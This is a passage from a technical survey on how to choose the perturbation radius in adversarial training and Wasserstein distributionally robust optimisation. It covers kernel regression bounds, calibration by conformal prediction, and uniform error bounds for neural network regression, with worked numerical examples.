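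Let γ be the noise correlation, the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢg(xᵢ) over functions g with norm at most 1. It measures how closely a function of limited roughness can follow the noise, and is unrelated to the exponent γ in the previous section. It equals (1/n)‖Σᵢ wᵢφ(xᵢ)‖. When the noise values are independent, the cross terms average to zero, so its mean square is (1/n²) Σᵢ k(xᵢ,xᵢ). This is 1/n for any kernel with k(x,x) = 1, including the Gaussian, so γ is of order 1/√n in any input dimension.

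The theorem in the paper bounds the excess risk by

4(2σR/ε + R²)(ε + γ)².

Multiplying out gives

8σR(ε + 2γ + γ²/ε) + 4R²(ε + γ)².

The term γ²/ε penalises a small radius, which lets f̂ become rough enough to follow the noise. The terms that grow with ε penalise a large radius, which flattens the fit. In the first bracket, only ε + γ²/ε depends on the radius. Its derivative, 1 − γ²/ε², is zero at ε = γ, where this part of the bound is 32σRγ. Here is the full bound for σ = R = 1 and γ = 0.01, which corresponds to about 10,000 examples:

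| Radius | 8σR(ε + 2γ + γ²/ε) | 4R²(ε + γ)² | Full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.3600 | 0.0009 | 0.3609 |
| 0.01 | 0.3200 | 0.0016 | 0.3216 |
| 0.02 | 0.3600 | 0.0036 | 0.3636 |

Getting the radius wrong by a factor of two raises the bound by only about 13%. The exact minimiser of the full bound satisfies ε + (R/σ)ε² = γ, which gives ε = 0.0099 in this example. If the noise is very weak, the quadratic term dominates and the best radius is closer to √(σγ/R), which does depend on the noise level.

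The bound is also loose. When k(x,x) = 1, |f₀| is at most R, so always predicting zero has an excess risk of at most R². With σ = R = 1 and ε = γ = 1/√n, the bound is below R² only when n exceeds about 1,050.

### Where the bound fails

The printed bound cannot hold at every radius. If f₀ = 0, the labels are pure noise and R = 0, so the bound is zero for every positive ε. But Ribeiro and colleagues' 2023 condition for a zero fit, proved for linear models, becomes ε ≥ γ/m when feature vectors replace the inputs, where m is the average of |wᵢ|. For Gaussian noise m is about 0.8, so at any radius below about 1.25γ, including ε = γ, the model fits some of the noise and its error is positive. The bound also fails when f₀ is nonzero but small enough relative to the noise.

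The error is in a step of the proof that limits ‖f̂‖ to (1 + γ/ε)R. You can repair it by comparing the training losses of f̂ and f₀ again and keeping m in the calculation. For ε > γ/m, a few lines of algebra give an excess risk of at most

4σR(γ + mε) + 2ε²(R² + F²),

where F is an upper limit on ‖f̂‖:

F = [2σR(mε + γ) + ε²R²] / [2σ(mε − γ)].

This version also penalises both extremes, since F grows without limit as ε falls towards γ/m. With the table's numbers and m = 0.8, the bound is 0.97 at ε = 0.013, 0.12 at 0.02 and 0.22 at 0.05. The best radius is now just under 2γ instead of γ. It still shrinks as 1/√n, and so does the bound.

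The repaired bound gives no information when the radius is below γ/m. But with a Gaussian kernel and distinct inputs, a small enough radius makes the model interpolate the training data, as in linear regression with more input variables than examples. The excess risk is then σ², however large n is.

### When a smaller radius could be better

The theorem includes another bound, and the excess risk is supposed to be below whichever of the two is smaller. Ribeiro and colleagues write it with a quantity β, renamed τ here because β stands for smoothness. Like γ, τ is the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢg(xᵢ), but over functions whose mean square on the training inputs is at most 1, however large their norm. The bound is

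4σRε + 10R²ε² + 16σ²τ².

No term has ε in the denominator, so a smaller radius never makes this bound worse. Once ε is below (σ/R)τ², the bound is of order σ²τ², which improves on the 1/√n rate if τ² shrinks faster than 1/√n.

With the linear kernel, k(x,z) = x·z, τ² is of order d/n, because a linear function has d coefficients and can match only about d/n of the noise variance. For n = 10,000, d = 10, σ = R = 1 and inputs of length at most 1, the bound is 0.057 at ε = 0.01, 0.020 at ε = 0.001 and 0.016 at ε = 0, which is ordinary least squares.

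According to the exact limits in the previous section, a radius of order 1/√n gives linear models with d fixed a squared error of order 1/n. The bound gives only 1/√n at that radius, because of the term 4σRε. Since it is only an upper bound, it does not show that such a radius is too large for linear models.

The Matérn kernels are a family with a parameter ν that sets how smooth the fitted functions are. They run from the exponential kernel at ν = 1/2 towards the Gaussian as ν grows. For these kernels the paper gives

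τ² of order n^(−2ν/(2ν+d)),

with a radius below σ/R times the same quantity. This is faster than 1/√n only if ν > d/2. In one dimension with ν = 5/2 the rate is n^(−5/6), so at n = 10,000 and σ = R the radius would be about 0.0005 instead of 0.01. In five dimensions the same kernel gains nothing. The condition ν > d/2 comes from a cautious assumption about how fast the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix fall. They actually fall faster for Matérn kernels, and putting the true rate into the same argument gives n^(−(2ν+d)/(2ν+2d)), which beats 1/√n for every ν.

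The definition of τ is a more serious problem. A Matérn or Gaussian kernel can fit any labels at distinct inputs, so g can match the noise exactly, which makes τ = 1 and the bound at least 16σ². Ribeiro and colleagues take the Matérn rate "informally" from a related quantity that also limits the norm of g. They add that the radius only has to be small enough. This is true for a linear kernel with d < n, but with a Matérn kernel a very small radius leads to interpolation and an error of σ². A Matérn radius that shrinks faster than 1/√n may well give a faster rate, but it needs a lower limit, which the paper does not give.

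### Why the default does not need the noise level

For kernel ridge regression with penalty λ‖f‖², the corresponding bound is 2(Rλ + σγ)²/λ, which is smallest at λ = σγ/R. As with the lasso, the best penalty depends on the unknown noise level, here through the ratio σ/R.

Adversarial training estimates this ratio as it fits. Ribeiro and colleagues solve the adversarial problem by repeated kernel ridge regression, reweighting the examples and updating λ after each fit. At the solution the penalty is

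λ = ε² + ε·(mean absolute residual)/‖f̂‖.

If the fit is close to the truth, the mean absolute residual is about 0.8σ and ‖f̂‖ is about R. With ε near γ, the penalty is then roughly 0.8σγ/R, close to the best value for ridge regression.

### Smooth and jagged targets

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the default radius, proportional to 1/√n, also adapts to the shape of the target by fitting a sine wave and a square wave with four kernels at increasing sample sizes. The table gives the fitted exponent p when test error is proportional to n^p, so a more negative p means that error falls faster as n grows. The baseline is kernel ridge regression with its penalty chosen by cross-validation.

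| Kernel | Sine, adversarial | Sine, ridge | Square, adversarial | Square, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn 1/2 | −0.92 | −1.02 | −0.67 | −0.73 |
| Matérn 3/2 | −1.06 | −1.07 | −0.45 | −0.73 |
| Matérn 5/2 | −1.08 | −1.08 | −0.37 | −0.63 |
| Gaussian | −1.04 | −1.14 | −0.13 | −0.24 |

On the sine wave, the error falls roughly as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n rate, without a smaller radius. Here the default nearly matches cross-validation.

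On the square wave, ridge regression has the better exponent for every kernel, although the paper describes the two methods as comparable here too. With the Matérn 5/2 kernel, ten times as much data divides the error by 4.3 for ridge regression and by 2.3 for adversarial training. A square wave has jumps, so it lies outside the function space of all four kernels, and no finite R describes it. The bounds above assume that f₀ is inside the space. For targets outside it, the paper adds the error of the best approximation with norm at most R, and approximating a jagged target well requires a large R. Cross-validation can allow that by lowering the penalty, whereas a fixed 1/√n schedule is less adaptable. A radius that shrinks faster might do better here, but this was not tested.

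### Real data, with and without an attack

The real datasets range from 60 to 4,898 examples. The scores below are R² on test data, before and after an attack that changes each input value by up to 0.1. Both methods use a kernel width chosen by cross-validation on clean data, and ridge regression also uses a penalty chosen this way.

| Dataset | n | Clean: default | Clean: ridge | Clean: ε = 0.1 | Attacked: default | Attacked: ridge | Attacked: ε = 0.1 |
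|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | 60 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Diabetes | 442 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| US crime | 1,994 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Wine quality | 4,898 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.17 | 0.11 |

On clean data the default radius does as well as cross-validated ridge regression. With the radius fixed at 0.1, the clean score falls below the default's by 0.03 on the smallest dataset and by 0.23 on the largest. The theory predicts this widening gap, since 1/√n is 0.13 at n = 60 but 0.014 at n = 4,898, although the datasets differ in more than size. A fixed radius of 0.01 stays within 0.02 of the default's clean score on all four datasets.

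The case for using a large fixed radius under attack is weaker than the Abalone results suggested. The large radius beats the default on wine quality, ties with it on pollution, and loses on the other two datasets. On US crime, for example, it lowers the clean score so much that the model still does worse than the default under attack.

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a kernel model on perturbed inputs. Under the same attack, it scored about the same as ridge regression. On US crime it scored 0.21, against 0.44 for the model trained with the default feature-space radius. They suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise, but the two training radii were not matched. With a Gaussian kernel, a feature-space radius of 0.1 covers Euclidean input changes of up to 0.02 at one end of the range of kernel widths they searched and up to 2.2 at the other. They also report the input-space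 training radius inconsistently, as 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the results. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of easier optimisation from that of a stronger training adversary.

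## Wasserstein robust optimisation: two rules for shrinking the radius

For linear and kernel models, the 1/√n radius came from working out the penalty that a perturbation adds to the loss. Distributionally robust optimisation gives the same rate for a much wider range of models. It treats the n training examples as an approximation of the distribution that produced them, and fits the model to the worst distribution within some distance of that approximation. Researchers have used two rules to choose this distance, and the rules give very different values in high dimension.

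### Balls of distributions

The Wasserstein distance measures how far you have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan pairs each bit of probability at a point Z in the first distribution with a destination Z′ in the second. The distance of order p is

W_p = min over plans of (E‖Z − Z′‖^p)^(1/p).

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Order 2 minimises the root mean square distance instead, and order ∞ minimises the largest distance. If the rightmost of 100 equally weighted points on a line moves a further 1 to the right, the new distribution is 0.01 from the old one in order 1, 0.1 in order 2 and 1 in order ∞.

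Write Pₙ for the training data, seen as a distribution with probability 1/n on each example, and ρ for the radius of the ball around it. The robust problem is

min over f of max { expected loss of f under Q : W_p(Q, Pₙ) ≤ ρ }.

With order ∞ and fixed labels, Wasserstein robust optimisation is adversarial training with ε = ρ. Within the ball, each example's probability mass can move at most ρ, so the worst distribution puts all of it at the point within ρ of the example where the loss is highest. This gives the pointwise maximum from the first section.

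A Wasserstein ball of finite order limits only the average movement. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, a tutorial by Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), describes such a ball as including perturbed samples Xᵢ + Δᵢ with a limit on the average size of the Δᵢ. The adversary can leave most examples alone and move a few a long way, or move part of one example's probability. In an example from *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015), all the data are at 0 and the loss is z². With an order-1 radius of ρ, the adversary can move a probability of ρ/t to distance t. The expected loss is then ρt, which grows without limit as t increases. Squared loss therefore needs order 2 or higher.

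For a smooth loss and a small radius ρ, the worst case adds about ρ times the slope of the loss with respect to the data. This slope is the maximum over the data for order 1, the root mean square for order 2 and the mean for order ∞. If the loss has slope 1 on 1% of the data and is flat elsewhere, the worst case adds about ρ for order 1, 0.1ρ for order 2 and 0.01ρ for order ∞. The gap between orders 2 and ∞ is smaller in linear regression with Gaussian noise, where the order-2 penalty is about 25% larger than the penalty from adversarial training (order ∞) at the same radius.

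### Making the ball contain the true distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose an order-1 ball large enough to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − q. Whenever it does, every model's robust loss is at least its true expected loss, because the robust loss is the maximum expected loss over all distributions in the ball.

They assume light tails, meaning that E exp(‖Z‖^a) is finite for some a > 1. For d > 2 and ρ ≤ 1, the probability that the true distribution lies outside the ball is then at most

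c₁·exp(−c₂·n·ρ^d),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the tails and on d. Setting this equal to q and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (log(c₁/q) / (c₂n))^(1/d).

Here d is the number of coordinates in a data point, including the label if there is one. When d = 1, the exponent is 1/2 instead of 1/d.

A sharper inequality would not remove the exponent, because turning the true distribution into Pₙ means moving all of its probability onto the training examples, and in high dimension most of the space is far from every example. If the true distribution is uniform on the ten-dimensional unit cube, the average distance from a random location to the nearest of 10,000 points is at least 0.33, however the points are placed. A ball around Pₙ therefore needs a radius of at least 0.33 to contain the true distribution. The table ignores constants, and its last column gives the radius under the other rule.

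| n | n^(−1/d), d = 3 | n^(−1/d), d = 10 | n^(−1/d), d = 100 | n^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.001 |

In ten dimensions, halving the containment radius takes 1,024 times as much data, and bringing it down to 0.01 takes 10²⁰ examples.

The radius tends to zero, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the robust solution then converges to the true optimum if the loss is continuous and grows at most linearly in the data. Convergence can fail if the loss has jumps. For example, if all the data are at 0, and the loss is 0 there but 1 everywhere to the right, then the worst-case loss is 1 at every positive radius. A loss that counts classification errors has jumps of this kind.

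They also call the containment radius too conservative in practice. The constants make the ball larger than necessary, and the formula does not use the training data. More importantly, the robust loss can exceed the true loss even when the true distribution lies outside the ball.

### Bounding the loss instead

A radius proportional to 1/√n is enough if the robust loss only has to exceed the true expected loss of a single fixed model. If the model's loss has standard deviation s on random data, its average training loss differs from its true expected loss by about s/√n, whatever the dimension. The robust loss with radius ρ adds about ρ times the slope of the loss, so a radius of a few times s/(slope·√n) makes up for the sampling error.

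The ratio of s to the slope need not grow with dimension. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the standard deviation of a smooth function of standard normal data is at most its root mean square slope, in any number of dimensions. With ρ = 1.64/√n, the order-2 robust loss of a fixed model therefore exceeds its true loss with probability of about 95% or more. At n = 10,000, this radius is 0.016.

Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so a useful guarantee has to hold for all candidate models at once. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves one for orders between 1 and 2. With a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithms, every model in the class satisfies with high probability

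true loss ≤ robust loss + a leftover of order 1/n.

The argument first shows that the slope of a loss controls how far its training average strays from its expectation. This step requires the data distribution to satisfy a transportation-information inequality, which replaces the Gaussian fact above. Gao then extends the result from one loss to a whole class, using a measure of how rich the class is. For order 1, the slopes of the losses must also have an upper limit, and for order 2 they must not change too abruptly. At n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the leftover is 0.0001, while the radius is 0.01. The leftover is small, but it means the robust loss is not quite an upper bound.

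*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes the leftover term for the Wasserstein distance of order 2. Its bound holds for radii from a multiple of 1/√n up to nearly half of a critical radius that does not depend on n. At the critical radius, the adversary can move the entire true distribution to points where some model in the class has its maximum loss. Beyond that radius, the model's robust loss equals its maximum loss and no longer depends on the data.

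The exact bound needs stronger assumptions. The data must lie in a compact convex set, and the losses must be twice differentiable, with derivatives that are bounded and do not change too fast. The average squared slope must also stay above a positive constant across the whole class of losses. A further condition on how the losses behave near their maxima makes the critical radius explicit. Without that condition, the same bound holds for radii up to a smaller, less explicit limit.

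Networks with ReLU activations have kinks, so they fail the differentiability condition. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, prove an exact bound that covers them, though the data space must still be compact and the class of losses must not be too rich. Their radius is in units of transport cost. If the cost is plain distance, a radius of order 1/√n has the same meaning as elsewhere in this section. If the cost is squared distance, that radius limits the mean squared movement to order 1/√n, and so the root mean square movement to order n^(−1/4), which at n = 10,000 is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Le and Malick describe their result as similar to that of Azizian and colleagues, but their radius shrinks more slowly when the cost is squared distance.

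The constants in such theorems are also too large to use. The radius in Le and Malick's theorem depends on the largest loss, a measure of the class's richness and a constant from the proof. If all three equal 1 and the failure probability is 5%, the formula gives a radius of 2.9 at n = 10,000. With a critical radius of 1, the theorem does not apply until n reaches about 2.6 million.

None of these three results directly covers ordinary adversarial training, which uses the order-∞ ball. At the same radius, this ball lies inside the other two, so its robust loss is smaller and may not exceed the true loss. When only 1% of the data have a steep loss, as in the earlier example, adversarial training needs ten times the order-2 radius to add the same amount to the loss.

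### Covering the true parameter

Another way to justify 1/√n starts from the fitted parameters. Each distribution in the ball has a best parameter, and these parameters form a set of plausible answers. *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation* (Blanchet, Murthy and Si, 2019) chooses the radius so that this set contains the true best parameter θ with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The ball only has to contain some distribution for which θ is the best choice, not necessarily the true distribution.

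Estimating a mean with squared loss shows why this is so much easier. The best parameter for a distribution is its mean, so we need the shortest distance the data can move to have mean θ. Shifting every point by θ minus the sample mean achieves this. When θ is the true mean, the distance is the size of the sample mean's error, which is below 1.96σ/√n about 95% of the time. The set of plausible answers at that radius is the usual confidence interval. Every point moves equally far, so here the same radius works for the pointwise ball too.

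With ten coordinates of variance 1, the 95% radius is 4.28/√n, or 0.043 at n = 10,000. The radius grows roughly in proportion to √d, where d is the number of coordinates, but it shrinks as 1/√n in any dimension.

Blanchet and colleagues state their rule as a budget of η/n on the mean squared distance. The corresponding radius is the square root, √(η/n), so it shrinks at the same rate as before. For a single mean with σ = 1 and n = 10,000, the radius is 0.0196 and the budget is 0.000384, or 3.84/n. Comparing papers requires checking whether each one reports the radius or the budget.

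For a general model, η comes from a limiting distribution that depends on the covariance of the loss gradients, which you can estimate from the data. The result assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters and twice differentiable, that the best parameter is unique, and that the data have finite variance and no boundary. It holds in the limit of large n with d fixed and does not cover perturbations measured in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm.

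The theorem also covers budgets that shrink faster or more slowly than 1/n. The borderline is again a radius of order 1/√n, with the same consequences on either side as Xie and Huo found for ℓ∞ perturbations of generalised linear models. (The paper's introduction swaps the faster and slower cases.)

Covering the true parameter does not make the estimate more accurate. In the mean example, the order-2 robust loss at θ is (ρ + r(θ))², where r(θ) is the root mean square distance of the data from θ. The sample mean minimises this loss at every radius ρ, so the perturbation does not change the estimate. The tutorial also mentions that, for estimating the inverse of a covariance matrix, the radius with the lowest expected error shrinks at a different rate, of order 1/n.

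### The portfolio experiment

Most people choose the radius by cross-validation. In their tutorial, Blanchet and colleagues warn that its usual forms can give inconsistent estimates in multivariate regression, and they doubt that five folds are always enough. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested how radii chosen from the data change with the sample size n.

They simulated a market of ten assets with normal returns, in which assets with higher average returns were also riskier. The investor minimises the average loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. With their order-1 ball, the robust objective equals the ordinary one plus 51ρ times the largest portfolio weight. The penalty for investing everything in one asset is therefore ten times the penalty for an equal split, and as ρ grows the solution approaches equal weights.

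With 30, 300 and 3,000 observations, increasing the radius improved performance on new data up to a point and then worsened it. Near that point, the probability that the robust objective exceeded the portfolio's true cost rose sharply towards 1. This happened in all the simulations, but the researchers could not explain it theoretically.

They then compared several ways of choosing the radius, averaging over 200 simulated datasets:

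- **Holdout:** fit on 80% of the data and keep the radius that does best on the other 20%.
- **Cross-validation:** repeat the holdout procedure on five folds and average the five radii.
- **Bootstrap:** draw 50 resamples and take the smallest radius at which the robust objective exceeds the estimated true cost in 90% of them, or in 75%.
- **Ideal:** use 200,000 extra samples to find the radius with the best true performance, which is impossible with real data.

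All of these radii shrank roughly as n^(−1/2). At that rate, a hundred times as much data divides the radius by 10. The containment rule gives n^(−1/10) for ten assets, which would divide it by only 1.6. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that the containment rate is too pessimistic in practice. Their evidence comes from a single simulated market with a convex loss, and it supports only the rate, not the size of the radius. The bootstrap radii were somewhat too large, so the robust objective exceeded the true cost more often than the intended 90% or 75% of the time.

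### Calibration by conformal prediction

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares robust calibration with conformal prediction, which needs no radius. Suppose you have K scores, such as the sizes of a model's errors on held-out examples, and you want to be 95% confident that a threshold covers at least 90% of future scores. The 90th percentile of the K scores is too low about half the time. Conformal prediction uses a higher percentile, and its simplest version moves up by 3.9 percentage points at K = 1,000. The robust method keeps the 90th percentile and adds a radius to its value.

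The ball has order ∞, as in adversarial training, but the scores are one-dimensional, so even containment needs a radius of order only 1/√K. If the scores lie in a bounded interval and their density is at least m throughout it, the radius

(1/m)·√(log(40)/(2K))

contains the true distribution with 95% confidence. At K = 1,000 this is 0.043/m. In practice m is usually unknown, so people tune the radius and lose the guarantee. Conformal prediction keeps its guarantee for any distribution.

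In simulations with a radius of c/√K, the constant c that met the 95% target was 1 for uniform scores, 4 for normal scores and 6 for exponential scores, so the 1/√K rate alone does not determine the radius. For normal scores and K = 1,000, the true 90th percentile is 1.28, while the robust threshold averaged 1.40 and the conformal threshold 1.55. This comparison favours the robust method, because its constant came from simulations in which the true distribution was known, and because the simplest conformal correction is loose. An exact binomial version would give about 1.37. Long and colleagues recommend conformal prediction by default, and a tuned robust radius mainly when scores are few and heavy-tailed.

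Their comparison applies to thresholds for an existing model. For training, Le and Malick say that selecting the radius efficiently needs further research.

### An attack of fixed size

If future scores may differ from the calibration scores by up to some amount, Long and colleagues add that amount to the threshold as a separate term. Adding calibration data shrinks the radius that covers sampling error but not this term.

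The same applies to attacks on a model's inputs. An attacker who moves every test input by r = 0.1 can shift the true distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to 0.1. A radius of 0.01 at n = 10,000 may be enough to bound the clean loss, but it gives no bound on the loss under this attack, and the radius falls further below r as n grows.

The theorem of Azizian and colleagues includes a margin ρₙ, of order 1/√n, for sampling error. As long as ρ stays below the upper limit described above, the robust loss at radius ρ bounds the expected loss under every distribution within √(ρ(ρ − ρₙ)) of the true one. To cover an attack of size 0.1 when ρₙ is 0.01, ρ must be about 0.105. With a hundred times as much data, ρₙ falls to 0.001 and the required ρ to about 0.1005. The required radius tends to the attack radius, not to zero, so the smoothing bias remains.

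## Neural network regression measured by the largest error

Most of the guarantees so far concern average error, and a model with a low average error can still be badly wrong in a small region. Imaizumi uses adversarial training to control the largest error over all inputs in the unit cube,

max over x of |f̂(x) − f₀(x)|,

where f̂ is the fitted network and f₀ the true function. The largest error matters if you want a confidence band around the whole curve, or if new inputs will come from a different distribution than the training inputs.

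The largest error can be much bigger than the root mean square error. A spike of height a with sides of slope 1 has a width of about a in each of the d input dimensions, so it covers about a^d of the inputs and adds about a^(d+2) to the average squared error. An average squared error of 1/n therefore allows a spike of height n^(−1/(d+2)). With d = 2 and n = 10,000, the spike could be 0.1 high while the root mean square error is 0.01.

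A ReLU network's largest error can shrink more slowly than its average error. ReLU networks are built from the function max(0, z), so their output is made of flat pieces that meet at sharp creases. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for least-squares ReLU networks of certain sizes, the largest error on the hardest problems shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)), however smooth the target is. The average error of some of these networks still shrinks at the minimax rate. With input dimension d = 10, smoothness β = 10 and n = 1,000,000, and ignoring constants, the root mean square error would be 0.01 and the largest error 0.28. To reduce the largest error, Ding and colleagues replace ReLU with a smoother function, while Imaizumi keeps ReLU and changes the training loss.

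### How the worst-case search finds a spike

Least squares measures the network's error only at the training inputs, so a spike between them does not increase the loss. An adversary with radius ε can reach the spike from every training input within ε of it.

Suppose the largest error is a, at the point x*. For any input within ε of x*, the worst error in the surrounding ball is then at least a. If each coordinate can move by up to ε and the input density is at least c, the share of inputs that close to x* is at least cε^d, even if x* is in a corner of the cube. The average worst-case squared error is therefore at least cε^d·a², which means

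a² ≤ (1/(cε^d)) × average worst-case squared error.

For uniform inputs on the unit square and ε = 0.1, at least 1% of inputs are within ε of the peak, so the conversion introduces a factor of 100. At ε = 0.05, the minimum share is 0.25% and the factor is 400. In d dimensions, halving the radius multiplies the factor by 2^d, which is 1,024 for d = 10.

### Why the label has to move with the input

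In this argument, the error is the distance between f̂ and f₀ at the perturbed point x′. Ordinary adversarial training instead compares f̂(x′) with Yᵢ, the label of the original input Xᵢ. So wherever f₀ slopes, even the true function has a positive loss, and a flatter function can have a lower loss.

Imaizumi uses one example to prove that ordinary adversarial training can be inconsistent. Half the inputs have first coordinate 0.3 and true value −1, and the other half have first coordinate 0.7 and true value +1. All other coordinates equal 0.5, and the labels are slightly noisy. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can move the first coordinate to any value between 0 and 0.8 for the first group, and between 0.2 and 1 for the second. Both training inputs lie in the overlap, where the best compromise between −1 and +1 is a prediction near 0. The squared error is therefore about 1 at both inputs, whatever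 the sample size.

The example is extreme because the radius exceeds the distance between the two inputs. With any radius below 0.2, the balls would not overlap, and the model could predict the average label at each input, which converges to the truth. The proposition therefore shows only that some fixed radius fails on some problem.

A smaller fixed radius can still cause a bias when the inputs fill the domain, because the penalty on slope from noisy labels also applies to flexible models. Take uniform inputs on the unit interval, f₀(x) = x, unlimited data and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For small ε, the penalty is about 1.6εσ times the total rise of the fitted function. The best fit follows the line in the middle and flattens it over a length a at each end. Raising the left plateau by a tiny amount t adds a²t to the squared error and saves 1.6εσt, so the two balance at

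a = √(1.6εσ),

which is also the largest error. With σ = 0.1, it is about 0.04 at ε = 0.01 and 0.013 at ε = 0.001. Cutting the radius tenfold cuts the largest error only about threefold.

### The corrected loss and its bound

Imaizumi's remedy is to replace each label with a preliminary estimate Ŷ of the whole function, such as an average over nearest neighbours or a spline fit. Training then minimises

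(1/n) Σᵢ max { (Ŷ(x′) − f(x′))² : ‖x′ − Xᵢ‖ ≤ ε }.

When the adversary moves the input, the target value now changes too. If Ŷ equaled the true function exactly, the true function would have zero loss at every radius, and flattening it would not reduce the loss.

Write W for the network's width, L for its depth and ζ² for the expected largest squared error of Ŷ. For large enough n, the theorem bounds the network's expected largest squared error by a constant times

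ε^(−d) · [ (WL)²·log(WL)·log n / n + (WL)^(−4β/d) + ε^(−d)·ζ² ].

The first term in the brackets measures complexity and grows with the size of the network. The second is the approximation error, which falls with size because larger networks can follow f₀ more closely. The third comes from the preprocessing, and its total factor is ε^(−2d), because the largest error appears on both sides of an inequality in the proof and solving for it squares the factor. In two dimensions the factors are:

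| Radius | Complexity and approximation, ε^(−d) | Preprocessing, ε^(−2d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 160,000 |

The complexity and approximation terms balance when WL is of order n^(d/(2d+4β)). The corollary states a larger WL, at which the complexity term may not shrink, but its proof uses this one. If Ŷ also converges at the minimax rate, all three quantities are of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to factors that are logarithmic or depend on ε.

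Imaizumi keeps ε above a fixed positive number, so these factors are constants and the corrected network reaches the minimax rate for the largest error, up to logarithms. But the constants are large. With β = 1, d = 2 and n = 10,000, each of the three quantities is about 0.01, and the bound is about 102 at ε = 0.1 and 1,608 at ε = 0.05. The bound falls below 1 only when n reaches about 100 million at ε = 0.1 and 26 billion at ε = 0.05.

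### Fixed with the correction, shrinking without it

No term in this bound penalises a large radius. The correction has removed the smoothing bias, so a larger ε only makes spikes easier to find. If ε were 1, every ball would cover the whole cube, and training would minimise the largest gap between the network and Ŷ.

Without the correction, ε would have to shrink to remove the smoothing bias. Imaizumi proves no theorem about a shrinking radius, so the effect on the bound described here is an inference from the volume argument. In the example with f₀(x) = x, the squared bias is 1.6εσ. To keep it within the minimax rate, ε must shrink at least as fast as n^(−2β/(2β+d)). In one dimension, the factor 1/ε then grows at least as fast as the minimax squared error falls, so their product never tends to zero. In two dimensions, the factor is 1/ε² and the product grows. Uncorrected training might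 still work with a shrinking radius, but this proof would not show it. The July 2023 version, the latest Imaizumi had posted by August 2025, contains no rule relating ε to n.

### How much of the work the preliminary estimate does

Ding and colleagues point out that the guarantee relies on a preliminary estimator that already converges everywhere. The labels enter the corrected loss only through Ŷ, so a flexible enough network could reduce the loss to zero by copying Ŷ.

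This gives a simpler bound. The trained network's loss is no higher than that of the best available network, which is at most the square of Ŷ's largest error plus the approximation error. The volume argument then bounds the largest gap between f̂ and Ŷ, once there are enough data for every ball of radius ε to contain roughly its expected share of the training inputs. The bound has ε^(−d) in place of ε^(−2d) and no complexity term, because no fresh noise enters the second stage. At ε = 0.1 in two dimensions, this replaces the factor of 10,000 with one of order 100.

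In both versions, the network's guarantee is never better than Ŷ's. Imaizumi also covers functions that are smooth in some places and rough in others, for which neural networks can have a better average error than kernel ridge regression. For these functions too, Ŷ must already converge at the minimax rate, and Imaizumi suggests using a wavelet estimator. The theorem shows that a network can keep the accuracy of a good preliminary estimate, but gives no reason to prefer the network to the estimate.

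### Simulations with one radius

Imaizumi's simulations compare corrected adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training and least squares on three target functions, with one, two and seven inputs. They use 400 to 1,600 examples, noise variances of 0.0001, 0.01 and 1, and a three-layer network of width 40. Both adversarial methods use a radius of 0.125. The largest error is the maximum over 10,000 random inputs, averaged over ten repetitions.

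With the correction, the largest error fell steadily as n grew in nearly all cases. Ordinary adversarial training did equally well in some cases but not others, which Imaizumi attributes to the shape of the target. With least squares, the largest error generally fell more slowly or not at all.

These results do not test the theorem closely, because Imaizumi computed Ŷ by averaging the three nearest labels at every sample size. In theory, the number of neighbours should be of order n^(2β/(2β+d)), which at n = 1,600 and β = 1 is about 137 in one dimension, 40 in two and 5 in seven. An average of three labels has noise of about 0.58σ however large n is, so this Ŷ does not converge. The corrected network improved anyway, perhaps because a network of this size cannot fit all the noise in Ŷ.

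The seven-input target contains the term 2/(x₁ + 0.01), which rises from 18 at x₁ = 0.1 to 200 at x₁ = 0, so the largest error for this target probably depends mostly on the fit near x₁ = 0. Imaizumi tried only one radius, so the simulations provide no evidence on how ε should change with n.

### Uncorrected training with a shrinking radius

For average error, a shrinking radius is enough to make uncorrected adversarial training consistent. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2024) bound the error of ReLU networks trained on the original labels in *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, with a radius that may depend on the sample size n. Their main measure is adversarial excess risk, the network's adversarial risk minus the lowest that any network in the class or any function of smoothness β can achieve. The attack radius r equals ε.

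The analysis assumes that β is at least 1, that perturbed inputs stay in the unit cube, and that the weights are limited so that the network's slope stays below K. It does not require a lower bound on the input density. The first result applies to losses that change at a bounded rate with the prediction, such as the absolute error.

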